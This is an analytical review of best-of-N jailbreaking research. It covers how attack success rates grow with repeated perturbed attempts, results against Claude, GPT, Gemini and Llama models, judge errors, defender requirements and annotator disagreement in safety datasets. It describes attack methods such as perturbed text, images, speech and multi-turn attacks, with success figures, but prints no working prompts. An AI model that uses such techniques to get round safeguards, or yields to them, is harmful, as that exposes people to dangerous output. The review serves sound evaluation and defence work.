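Halder and colleagues repeatedly sampled responses to plain harmful requests and to the same requests with adversarial text added by automated attacks. The open models they tested had 3 to 70 billion parameters. Plain requests gave curves close to a power law, while strong adversarial text gave curves that bent towards an exponential. For Llama 3.2 3B, most plain requests had a nearly 100 percent chance of a safe response. With the adversarial text, even the safest requests had only about a 90 percent chance, so the minimum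 chance of an unsafe response, p_min, was about 0.1. A stronger commercial model stayed close to a power law under attack.

They also derive the two curves from the physics of spin glasses, which are magnets whose atoms interact in a disordered way. The adversarial text acts like an outside magnetic field that pulls the model towards unsafe responses. A weak field preserves the power law, and a strong one produces the exponential. But most of the explanation comes from the simpler argument from p_min, which doesn't depend on whether a language model resembles a magnet.

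Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law and the crossover. In his model, the exponent keeps drifting slowly upwards as N grows, because he assumes instead that the logarithm of p is approximately normally distributed across requests. Such a distribution has fewer requests with p extremely close to zero than any power law would require. As N increases, very hard requests become scarcer and the remaining share falls faster.

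His measurements support the drift. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the exponent rose from 0.33 at N = 30 to 0.89 at N = 3,000 when scored by his main judge, and from 0.13 to 0.65 when scored by a stricter one. At an exponent of 0.33, a tenfold increase in N leaves 47 percent of the remaining requests, compared with 13 percent at 0.89. No single request accounted for more than half of the remaining share until N passed 5,000, so one unusually hard request can't explain the rise.

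Biroli then fitted his model and the Beta model to data with N up to 100 and used both to predict the remaining share for N up to 10,000. By the main judge, his model's predictions for two Qwen models were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta model's by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. These errors look larger than SABER's 1.66 points partly because they are ratios rather than differences in percentage points. If 0.2 percent of requests remain and a model predicts 0.1 percent, it is off by a factor of two but by only 0.1 percentage points.

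Most of SABER's errors are in the direction Biroli would expect. If the exponent rises with N, a forecast that holds it fixed will underestimate success, and nine of SABER's twelve predictions were too low while two were too high. This is weak evidence, because there are only twelve combinations and they share the same requests.

### A small test set can imitate an exponential

Biroli attributes the crossover to the size of the test set. In a set of P requests, the remaining share is

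1 − ASR@N = (1/P) × Σ (1 − pᵢ)^N.

Each term is an exponential in N. With many requests, the sum can follow a smooth, slowly falling curve over a wide range of N. Eventually the term for the request with the lowest p makes up almost all of the sum, which is then approximately (1 − p_min)^N / P, a pure exponential. This happens in any finite set whose hardest request has a p above zero, even if the wider population contains much harder requests.

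He tested the idea by computing the curve for random subsets of his 400 requests. Each subset followed the general curve at first and then became exponential, with the change coming at a higher N for larger subsets. If the model itself had caused the crossover, it should have occurred at the same N for every subset. The limited number of requests is also another possible explanation for the Llama 3 8B result. The attack succeeded on all 159 requests, but a larger set might have included harder ones that restored the slow tail.

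Errors by the judge can have a similar effect. If a judge wrongly marks 1 percent of refusals as harmful, every request has a measured p of at least about 0.01, and the curve must turn exponential at around 100 attempts. Biroli's main judge made many such errors. On Qwen 2.5 3B it marked 4.4 percent of responses as harmful, but a blind human review found that only 14 percent of its positive verdicts were correct. For the 20 hardest requests, the reviewer checked 97 successes that only this judge had recorded and confirmed two. The crossover for this model came at about 100 attempts with the main judge, but beyond 10,000 with the stricter judge, whose positive verdicts were right 79 percent of the time. These results, which Biroli reports himself, suggest that mistaken verdicts, together with the finite test set, produced the early crossover in his data.

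None of this refutes Halder and colleagues. Their exponential appears when the attack gets stronger, while Biroli studies a growing number of attempts under a fixed attack. He also says his framework doesn't cover the kinds of attack they used. Strong adversarial text may well leave no request with a p near zero, in which case the exponential is real. Repeating the subset test on their data would show whether their crossover also moves as the test set grows.

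Biroli's drifting exponent is the better supported of the two explanations for random perturbations, since it predicts data that the fit did not use. But his five models have only 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of his perturbations are random noise added to the numbers that represent words inside the model, which requires access to the weights. In one check, he changed the characters of a request instead and found the same general form with different fitted values.

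### Variation between versions and between samples

Each new attempt in a best-of-N attack changes the wording and samples a new response, so ASR@N combines the effects of both. Suppose that 5 percent of attempts at a request succeed. Every version of the request might have a p of 0.05, or one version in 20 might always succeed and the others always fail. Twenty attempts with a new version each time have a 64 percent chance of at least one success in both cases, so the usual experiment can't distinguish them. Sampling 20 responses to a single randomly chosen version can, because the chance is still 64 percent in the first case but only 5 percent in the second.

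Biroli therefore sampled many responses to each of many perturbed versions. If a version v has compliance probability p_v, the chance that M responses to each of N versions all fail is

[average over v of (1 − p_v)^M]^N.

Averaging this over the requests gives the overall failure rate. Each source of variation (between requests, between versions of a request, and between responses to the same version) enters the formula in a different place, so an experiment that varies both N and M can estimate them separately.

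His explanation for the variation borrows from physics, where a particle needs a random push of heat to cross a barrier. He writes the compliance probability of a version as

p_v = e^(−B − h/T),

capped at 1. B is a barrier that belongs to the request, h is an additional barrier that varies from one version to the next, and T is the temperature setting. When he repeated the experiment at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5, the estimated B stayed roughly constant and the contribution of h shrank as the temperature rose, as the formula requires. The model's internal state at the end of the request, before it had produced any of the response, predicted about 69 percent of the variation between versions in the logarithm of p_v. Much of the luck is thus already settled when the response begins.

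Biroli's formula can't be right at all temperatures, though. As T approaches 0, h/T grows without limit and the formula makes every version safe, yet the perturbed requests in the experiments by Hughes and colleagues kept succeeding at temperature 0. A version that makes the harmful answer more likely than the refusal should succeed more often as the temperature falls, but in the formula a lower temperature can never raise p_v, because h is never negative.

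### What a defender would need

The argument about the curve's shape mostly concerns the requests that remain after many attempts have succeeded on the others. A provider that wants to keep attacks rare is at the opposite end of the curve, where ASR@N is close to N times the average p. To hold an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts at one request to a 1 percent chance of success, the provider needs

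1 − (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.01,

which gives a p of about one in a million. An ASR@10,000 of 1 percent over a whole test set could also arise if 1 percent of the requests always succeeded, but then the other 99 percent would need a p far below one in a million.

In Biroli's results, a typical request had a p of about 49 percent in the version of Qwen 2.5 7B without chat training and about 1.2 percent in the chat version, under the same perturbations. Training had lowered p by a factor of about 40, and reaching one in a million would take a further factor of about 12,000. The exact figures depend on the strength of the perturbations and on his lenient judge, although by the stricter judge the chat model's typical p was still about 0.2 percent.

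Confirming that a model meets the standard would also be hard. To be 95 percent confident that p is no higher than one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million attempts without a single success. Judges are far too inaccurate for this. Biroli estimates that his main judge wrongly flagged about 1.4 percent of the responses to the hardest requests. At that rate, 3 million attempts would produce about 42,000 false alarms. Judges also miss harmful answers. The human reviewer found three harmful responses among 96 that both of Biroli's judges had passed.

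A provider can reduce the risk by lowering p or limiting N. Lowering p slows the attack in proportion. If p falls from 0.05 to 0.005, the attacker needs 139 attempts instead of 14 for an even chance of success. This is a real gain, but it may delay an automated attacker only briefly. How much further p can fall depends on what causes the occasional compliance, and contradictory demonstrations are only one possible cause.

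A provider can also reduce the product of N and p by limiting N. To keep the chance of success at 1 percent, it could allow about 100 attempts at a request with a p of 0.0001, or 10 at a request with a p of 0.001. At a p of 0.05, a single attempt already has a 5 percent chance of success, so no limit on repetition would be strict enough. A limit also has to count attempts at the same goal together, even when the wording changes or the attempts come from different accounts. If anyone can download a model's weights, the developer can't limit N and has to rely on a low p.

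## What did the best-of-N experiments find, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

The best-known figures come from Hughes and colleagues, who tried up to 10,000 perturbed versions of each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench on leading models of 2024. They left out HarmBench's copyright requests, the category in which Larsen later found refusals least stable, so inconsistent refusals in that category can't explain their results.

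The researchers ran the models at temperature 1 and kept trying each request until GPT-4o judged a response harmful or the attempts ran out. They then read every flagged response and reclassified those they considered harmless. They also tested a version that presents the request as text in an image whose appearance varies at random. The table gives the percentage of requests that yielded at least one harmful answer.

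| Model | Text, up to 10,000 attempts | Images, up to 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 92 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78 | 33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50 | 25 |

The text figure for Claude 3 Opus comes from Hughes and colleagues' post announcing the paper. With a single plain attempt per request, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one of the 159 requests (0.6 percent), and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave none. Four models that accept speech gave harmful answers to between 59 and 87 percent of spoken requests after up to 7,200 attempts.

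Many of the successes came early. After 100 attempts per request, the attack had succeeded on 50 percent of requests to GPT-4o and 41 percent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first 100 attempts produced more than half of the successes that 10,000 attempts did on the Claude and GPT models, but only 22 to 30 percent on the Gemini models. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of running the attack on GPT-4o with 100 attempts per request at $9, so even in 2024 the price would not have deterred many people.

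Extra defences reduced the attack's success rate but did not stop it. One Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters had been trained with "circuit breakers", which disrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. The attack succeeded on 52 percent of requests to that model, compared with 94 percent for an ordinary Llama model of the same size.

With 159 requests, sampling error alone is about 6 percentage points either way on a figure like 78 percent. The paper's error bars come from reshuffling the recorded attempts, so they show how much the result depends on the chance order of attempts, but not how much it would change with other requests. Sampling error could easily explain the gap between 92 and 89 percent, but the gap between 92 and 50 percent is far too large for that.

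### Repetition or rewording?

Comparing 78 percent with 0.6 percent overstates the effect of the perturbations, because the two tests differ in the number of attempts as well as the wording. To separate these effects, Hughes and colleagues sent each plain request 500 times at temperature 1 and compared the results with those of 500 perturbed attempts. The perturbed attempts succeeded on 24 percent of requests for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 56 percent for GPT-4o and 68 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates were 3.5, 22 and 3.5 times those for plain repetition, which implies that plain repetition succeeded on about 7, 2.5 and 19 percent of requests.

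The paper has probably swapped the last two models. A power law drawn through its results for 100 and 10,000 attempts predicts about 69 percent for GPT-4o at 500 attempts and 56 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the reverse of the figures in the text. The same passage gives a 56 percent success rate for the image attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 500 attempts, but the main results give 33 percent after 7,200, and a cumulative success rate can't fall. If the models are swapped, 500 plain attempts raised the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0.6 to only about 2.5 percent, and perturbing the requests raised it to 56 percent. The overall range of 3.5 to 22 holds either way.

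Plain repetition can work much better against other models. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, without changing the wording. No request succeeded when they sampled one response for each. When they sampled 100 responses per request at temperature 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models, a model judge counted 50 percent of the requests as successful, and one researcher who read the responses informally counted about 42 percent.

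The same study shows why attacks should be compared at equal numbers of attempts. Against the open model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64 percent of requests using up to 25 responses for each, while one that wraps the request in a fictional scenario succeeded on 32 percent using a single response. When both could use up to five responses, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16 percent and the fictional attack's rose to 66 percent. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

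Hughes and colleagues also repeated the best-of-N attack at temperature 0, where nearly all the variation comes from the wording. The success rate on text fell by only 0.7 points for Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest drop. Random sampling therefore helps the attack, but for most of the models tested, an attacker could do almost as well without it.

### Do successful prompts keep working?

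A perturbed request that has succeeded once might be a reliable key to the model, or it might have been lucky. Hughes and colleagues resent each successful prompt 100 times. At temperature 1, the text prompts produced a harmful answer again about 30 percent of the time, ranging from 15 percent on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (The paper's introduction gives about 20 percent, but the averages for the six models support the higher figure.)

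A repeat rate of 30 percent is still much higher than the success rate of a fresh attempt. Nearly half the successes on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came after the first 100 attempts, which suggests that a fresh attempt at those requests had about a 1 percent chance or less. If the prompts that eventually worked on those requests had been no better than any other version, they would have worked again about 1 percent of the time. The remaining prompts would then have needed a repeat rate of about 86 percent to bring the average up to 46 percent. It is more likely that some wordings weaken a refusal.

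When the researchers sent the successful prompts again at temperature 0, most either worked nearly every time or failed nearly every time. The average repeat rate at this setting is therefore a rough estimate of the share of original successes that depended on the wording alone. It was about 52 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50 percent for Claude 3 Opus, but only 15 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the other successes, refusal was still the model's most likely response to that exact wording, and the attacker had also needed a lucky sample. This fits the temperature experiment, in which attack success at temperature 0 fell most for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model where attacks depended most on lucky samples, and least for Claude 3 Opus.

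Nobody knows why one random version works and another fails. Hughes and colleagues found no relationship between the surface changes and the content of the requests. They also gave the models lists of successful and unsuccessful versions, and the models' descriptions of the two lists did not differ significantly.

The difficulty of a request is more predictable. The researchers ranked the 159 requests by how many attempts each needed and compared the rankings between models. For most pairs of models, the rank correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. For the model with circuit breakers, it was only 0.3 to 0.5. Even where the order was similar, the number of attempts a request needed varied a good deal between models. Models trained separately by different companies thus have weak refusals for similar kinds of requests, which could be due to similar training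 data or the nature of the requests.

### Results on newer models

The models in the main experiment are now about two years old, and Hughes and colleagues told other developers about the attack through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, before publishing it. Newer models may well resist it better, but few best-of-N results for them have been published.

In a discussion of the paper, a member of Hughes's team reported a success rate of 69.2 percent on o1-mini after 3,000 attempts, compared with nearly 90 percent on GPT-4o mini. OpenAI had trained o1-mini to reason before answering, and the comparison suggests that this training made the model somewhat harder to attack. The version of the paper published at NeurIPS adds o1 to the models on which the attack works. The newest commercial model with a measured rate is GPT-4.1 mini, from 2025. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk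 in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* recorded a rate of 88.6 percent on it after 1,000 attempts, as scored by one of the paper's judges. The results below for stronger models from 2025 and 2026 all concern other attacks, so they don't give best-of-N success rates for the newest models.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) is the nearest substitute. One of its four families of attack disguises a request by applying fixed transformations to the text. Hughes and colleagues place their own text perturbations in this broad category. In roughly 50,000 attempts on each model, this family produced 80 harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.8 (a reported rate of 0.17 percent) and 17 from Claude Fable 5 (0.04 percent).

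These are shares of attempts, so they can't be compared directly with the 78 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is a share of requests. They do give an upper limit, because ASR@N can't exceed N times the average compliance probability. If the attempts were spread evenly over the requests, 100 attempts per request would succeed on at most 17 percent of requests to Opus 4.8 and 4 percent to Fable 5. With the same number of attempts, best-of-N succeeded on 41 percent of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The requests, transformations and judges all differ, but this looks like a substantial improvement.

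For 10,000 attempts, the limit exceeds 100 percent on both models, so it is useless. A newer model may also be less resistant than the last. A single persuasive rewording succeeded in 0.42 percent of attempts on Fable 5 and 7.63 percent on its successor, Fable 5.1.

Some developers and researchers now report success rates after one attempt and after many, though for other kinds of attack. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives both figures for attacks developed with full access to open models and then used on closed ones. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* takes its figures for Claude Opus 4.5 from the system card, Anthropic's published report on the model's tests. VentureBeat also reported on the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which covers prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

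| Model and test | One attempt (%) | Repeated attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, adaptive attack from open models | 11.9 | 44 (full budget) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 4.7 | 63.0 (100 attempts) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompt injection through a graphical interface | 17.8 | 78.6 (200 attempts) |
| The same test with added safeguards | not given | 57.1 (200 attempts) |

If every target had the same 4.7 percent chance of being breached per attempt, 100 independent attempts would give a success rate of 99 percent. The rate for Opus 4.5 was only 63 percent, so some targets are probably far harder than others. Repetition helps some attacks very little. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, the success rate of a different attack on Claude Sonnet 4 rose only from 1.3 to 2 percent over its full budget. The prompt injection that succeeded so often through a graphical interface never succeeded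 against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures security by the attacker's costs. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many requests, in this case requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. They found none that cost less than an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing this figure with the $9 for GPT-4o doesn't show how much more expensive attacks have become, because best-of-N needs only one success on each request and its prompts seldom work reliably.

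Current products also have safeguards outside the model, such as the classifiers Anthropic uses to screen requests and responses. Kumari's *Explained* reports that Anthropic found these classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86 to 4.4 percent. Hughes and colleagues tested Gemini with its optional safety filter switched off, and one of them expected input and output classifiers to change the slope of the success curve significantly. Testing a model without these safeguards may therefore overstate how easily an attacker could defeat the complete product.

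### Why multi-turn attacks are a different case

Many recent reports of repeated attacks concern multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker continues one conversation and adapts each message to the model's last reply. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* describes a test of 15 closed models by the networking company Cisco. Against Gemini 3 Pro, about 18 percent of single-turn attacks and 73 percent of multi-turn attacks succeeded. The success rate rose from a few percent to nearly 25 percent for GPT-5.4, and from a few percent to between 11 and 16 percent for Anthropic's Claude models.

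These increases can't be attributed to extra attempts alone, because earlier messages stay in the conversation and the attempts are therefore not independent. Amazon's Nova models, by contrast, had lower failure rates in the multi-turn test. More independent attempts of the same kind cannot lower the chance that at least one succeeds, so the two tests must differ in more than the number of attempts. The single-turn results are more relevant to paraphrase jailbreaks. In that test, Cisco found that Soft Paraphrase was one of the three procedures that most affected the rankings.

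### False alarms accumulate too

The judge's mistakes build up with repetition in the same way as harmful answers. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, independently each time, a request that never gets a harmful answer will still appear to succeed within N attempts with probability

1 − (1 − f)^N.

If a judge wrongly marks 0.1 percent of harmless responses as harmful (f = 0.1 percent) and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 9.5 percent in 100 attempts, 63 percent in 1,000 and over 99.9 percent in 10,000. That accuracy would be excellent for most purposes, but a best-of-N test with 10,000 attempts would show a nearly 100 percent success rate against a perfectly safe model.

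In practice, the judge's errors tend to cluster on certain requests, which reduces their effect in the same way that variation in p lowers ASR@N. Even so, an error rate measured on single responses is weak evidence that the judge is reliable across thousands. A tester should check the judge on the whole procedure, including the selection of one success from thousands of responses. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this too.

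Missed harmful answers matter much less under repetition. Missing half of them has the same effect as halving p. If p is 1 percent, the measured chance of success within 1,000 attempts would drop from just under 100 percent to 99.3 percent. Judge errors therefore tend to make a best-of-N rate too high, unless someone reviews the results.

Hughes and colleagues read the responses that their judge flagged as successful jailbreaks, after automatically filtering out common kinds of false alarm. The judge often flagged responses that merely restated the request, were too short to contain useful detail, or tried to decode the altered text as though it were a puzzle. Because of these checks, the headline rates are much more reliable than a purely automatic count would be.

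Manual review can also push the rate too low, because the attack stops at the first flagged response. Suppose a request has a p of 0.05 percent and the judge wrongly flags 0.1 percent of responses. The first flagged response is then a real success only about a third of the time. Otherwise, the reviewer rejects it and records a failure, even though an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would have had a 99 percent chance of success. Hughes and colleagues attribute the flattening of the success curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 at high N to these reclassified responses and suggest resuming the attack after each false alarm.

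The same problem may explain a discrepancy in the Llama 3 8B results. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* treats the attack as successful on all 159 requests, whereas Hughes and colleagues report a 94 percent success rate for their ordinary Llama model. If the difference consists of false alarms, about ten of the requests never had a confirmed success, and the judge's errors partly explain the unusually fast curve for that model.

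### Refusal phrases and model judges

The crudest judge searches for stock refusal phrases and counts any response without one as a success. Halder and colleagues compared this method with a model judge on four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4, and found that the phrase search gave higher success rates. Because a response without a refusal phrase can still be incoherent, off-topic or factually wrong, they used a model judge, Mistral 7B, for their main experiments.

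The repeated plain requests to Llama 2 show how large the difference can become. Nguyen and colleagues scored the results in four ways.

| Method | Requests with at least one success in 100 (%) |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase | 100 |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80 |
| Qwen3 30B with written criteria | 50 |
| Informal manual review | about 42 |

Llama 2 failed on every request when responses were scored by searching for refusal phrases, but a researcher who read the responses found a harmful one for fewer than half of the requests. Some of the other responses were incoherent text that contained words from the request. A hundred draws at temperature 0.8 give the model many chances to produce such text, and a single response without a refusal phrase counts as a failure on that request.

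The classifier's 80 percent also depends on a separate scoring model, which first picked the response for the classifier to assess. The human figure rests on one author's subjective judgement, without formal criteria. But it agrees quite well with the Qwen3 judge, both overall and on the cases that judge rated successful, which makes 50 percent more credible than 80 or 100. Even the lowest figure is a real increase over the zero successes with single responses. Bad scoring produced some of the apparent gain from repetition, but probably not all of it.

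Changing the judge can change how attacks rank as well as their success rates. In another part of the study, attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data had a success rate of 96 percent under the phrase search, the highest of eight attacks, and 2.7 percent under the Qwen3 judge, the lowest. The researchers read 50 of the responses from Vicuna and found that 31 had translated the request back into English instead of answering it. The fictional-scenario attack had no successes under the classifier but a 37 percent success rate under the Qwen3 judge. A reader comparing success rates from different papers therefore can't correct for the judges by assuming that one is more lenient by a fixed amount.

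### When the judge's verdict is random

A model judge also samples its verdict, unless its temperature is 0, so it may label the same response differently on another try. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) of Qualcomm measured how much this matters for best-of-N jailbreaking and three other attacks. They attacked five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and judged the responses with two versions of Llama Guard, which Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.

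They asked the judge for up to ten verdicts on each apparent success and counted it only if every verdict was "harmful". Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points, with the largest fall for best-of-N jailbreaking on the 70-billion-parameter model. The fall disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so it came entirely from the judge's randomness. Raising the judge's temperature to 1 changed the success rate by up to 54 points. The paper's introduction calls this inflation, but its results section reports a drop from 86 to 32 percent for a multi-turn attack when all ten verdicts had to agree.

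The scoring rule should produce a drop because it requires every verdict to be "harmful." If a judge calls a borderline response harmful 90 percent of the time, the chance that it does so ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or 35 percent. Best-of-N scoring accepts a single "harmful" verdict, so the same randomness can raise the published success rate. If the judge calls each of ten borderline responses harmful only 10 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success is 65 percent.

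Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that published success rates are systematically inflated. They mention a prompt that worked in only five of ten attempts, although the attack's reported success rate was 80 percent. This criticism is only partly right for best-of-N jailbreaking. An attacker who wants one harmful answer succeeds once it appears, even if the prompt never works again. Consistency matters to someone who wants to save or share a prompt, and Hughes and colleagues tested it by resending their successful prompts.

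The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the test sets were tiny. In one comparison, best-of-N rates varied by 50 percentage points between runs that differed only in the random seed. That comparison used only ten requests, so each changed result moved the rate by 10 points. The direction of the main finding is more certain, since the fall disappeared at a judge temperature of 0. Using that setting is an easy improvement for testers, but it removes only random errors. If the judge has a systematic error on one kind of response, it will still misclassify that kind every time.

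### How harmful is a successful answer?

Hughes and colleagues counted a response as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if the answer was incomplete, reasoning that someone could still misuse a fragment. They describe most of the successful answers as comprehensive, but their rates don't separate these from the partial ones. The 78 percent attack success rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore doesn't mean it gave usable instructions for 78 percent of the requests.

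The criteria that Nguyen and colleagues gave to their Qwen3 judge are more demanding. They come from StrongREJECT, a published method for scoring jailbreaks. The judge first decides whether the response is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), then rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

(1 − r) × (s + c − 2)/8,

which runs from 0 to 1, and the study counts a score above 0.5 as a success. A response with middling ratings of 3 and 3 scores exactly 0.5 and fails, while one with 4 and 3 passes. Vague answers thus drop out. But a convincing answer can still be wrong, and a judge that doesn't know the correct procedure may not notice. Nguyen and colleagues also used a different model from the one in the original method, so the original checks of its accuracy don't carry over.

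The Frontier Model Forum's framework for jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards is meant to help assess whether an answer would actually help someone cause harm. According to Kumari, its criteria are what new capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easily someone can use the jailbreak and how easily others can discover it. Best-of-N jailbreaking is very easy to discover and fairly easy to use, although most of its successes need a fresh search for each request. Its success rate doesn't measure the capability it unlocks. An attack that gets one detailed, correct answer about a dangerous weapon could matter more than an attack with a much higher ASR that gets hundreds of answers anyone could find in a library.

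## How does disagreement among demonstrators become a chance of compliance?

Two widely used public datasets for safety training appear to contain many contradictions. Both consist of pairs of responses to the same request, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had GPT-4o mini judge every response in PKU-SafeRLHF and in the single-turn part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. It labelled 82.2 percent of PKU-SafeRLHF's chosen responses unsafe and 87.2 percent of HH-RLHF's rejected responses safe.

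These percentages come mostly from what the labels mean. In PKU-SafeRLHF, "chosen" marks the safer of two responses, and both may be harmful. In HH-RLHF, "rejected" marks the less helpful response, which may be safe. Annotators could follow either rule perfectly and still produce these percentages, so the audit doesn't measure how often annotators disagree.

Kumar and colleagues kept only the 10,931 of 92,840 pairs (11.8 percent) in which the chosen response was safe and the rejected one was unsafe. Subtracting their published percentages from one another shows what the discarded pairs contained.

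| Type of pair | PKU-SafeRLHF (%) | HH-RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe chosen, unsafe rejected | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| Both unsafe | 81.9 | 4.8 |
| Both safe | 1.8 | 85.4 |
| Unsafe chosen, safe rejected | 0.3 | 1.8 |

Only the pairs in the last row prefer an unsafe response to a safe one, and they are rare in both datasets, so Kumar and colleagues go too far in describing the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as effectively inverted. The bigger problem is that most pairs compare two harmful responses or two harmless ones, which gives a model little information about when to refuse. Using the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as demonstrations for SFT would be much worse, since about four in five of them are harmful.

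Combining the datasets can also create contradictions that no annotator intended. In one HH-RLHF pair, the user asks for a politician's home address, and the rejected response is a polite refusal. In a dataset that rewards safety, that refusal would be the preferred response.

The audit's percentages depend on its judge, GPT-4o mini, which agreed with human labels on 93 percent of 200 responses from the models in the study. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, it labeled a response safe that the humans considered unsafe. If it made similar errors on the datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF contains more unsafe chosen responses than reported, and HH-RLHF contains somewhat fewer safe rejected ones.

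### How often do annotators disagree?

Measuring disagreement requires several people to label the same item, and how much they disagree depends on what they are asked. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) and *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) asked annotators whether a model had refused. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) asked three annotators the same question about each of 1,725 exchanges, and also whether the request and the response were harmful. The scores below are kappas, which correct for agreement expected by chance and equal 1 when agreement is perfect.

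| Question | Study | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | *SORRY-Bench* | 0.905 |
| Did the model refuse? | *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* | 0.89 |
| Did the model refuse? | Rao and colleagues | 0.72 |
| Is the request harmful? | Rao and colleagues | 0.55 |
| Is the response harmful? | Rao and colleagues | 0.50 |

People mostly agree on whether a response is a refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three annotators labelled responses to the XSTest questions, and each pair agreed on 90 to 95 percent of them.

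Annotators agree much less on what is harmful. If they considered half of the requests harmful, a kappa of 0.55 would mean that two annotators disagreed on more than a fifth of the requests. Of the three questions, this one is closest to a demonstrator's decision, because demonstrators will probably refuse requests they consider harmful and answer those they consider harmless.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, compares human and automatic labels for how a model should respond to a request. The human annotators had labelled similar requests for several months. For each request, the annotators and the automatic labeller each chose between compliance, a firm refusal and a gentler refusal for sensitive subjects such as self-harm. The human label matched on 85 percent of the requests that the automatic labeller marked for compliance,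 90 percent of those it marked for firm refusal and 96 percent of those it marked for gentle refusal. Because this compares people with a program, it gives only a rough idea of how often two people would differ.

Disagreement about harm can be much lower. In *Code Red!* (2025), three of the researchers graded 1,000 responses to programming requests after discussing the labels and working through examples. Their agreement was 0.95 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports an alpha of about 0.80 for harm ratings overall, but only 0.534 for the outputs of Claude Sonnet 3.5. Some requests and responses are harder to judge than others, and graders who have talked through the difficult cases will agree more than graders who haven't.

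*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides the largest set of repeated judgements. Excluding careless raters, it contains 104 people's ratings of each of 350 conversations in which a user tried to provoke a chatbot. Just over 60 percent of the ratings were "safe", 33 percent "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure". These totals don't show whether people disagreed about the same conversations, but the majority of raters and an in-house safety expert reached different verdicts on 34 percent of them. In most of these cases, only the expert considered the conversation unsafe.

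The DICES conversations probably show more disagreement than ordinary training data, because Aroyo and colleagues chose provocative conversations and recruited raters from varied backgrounds. They also counted a conversation as unsafe if a rater objected on any of 16 questions, which covered political endorsements as well as serious harm.

### Why do careful annotators disagree?

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for the reasons in the same ratings. For each rater, they fitted a short list of readable rules, such as one that labels a conversation unsafe if it contains a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject. They then compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to the expert's labels.

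Some raters misread the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot's reply was fine. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. Experts labeled such replies safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover them. Raters also differed in their values. Oesterling and colleagues found systematic differences between age groups and between education levels, though they don't claim that age or education caused them.

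Only some of these disagreements could lead a model to comply with harmful requests, and the ones that matter most for jailbreaks are about whether to answer at all. By contrast, a rater who dislikes a change of subject would presumably write a firmer refusal if asked for a demonstration. In an example from Mu and colleagues, annotators ranking replies about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere. The annotators had filled a gap in the instructions with their own assumptions, but none of them wanted the model to give harmful advice.

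A single response can also both refuse and comply, which its label may not show. *CourtGuard* (2026) examined why a single safe-or-unsafe verdict often differed from the labels in the *WildGuard* dataset. One reason was that some responses open with a refusal and then supply the harmful content. Even if "refused" is a correct label for such a response, a developer who selects demonstrations by that label also trains the model to produce the harmful part.

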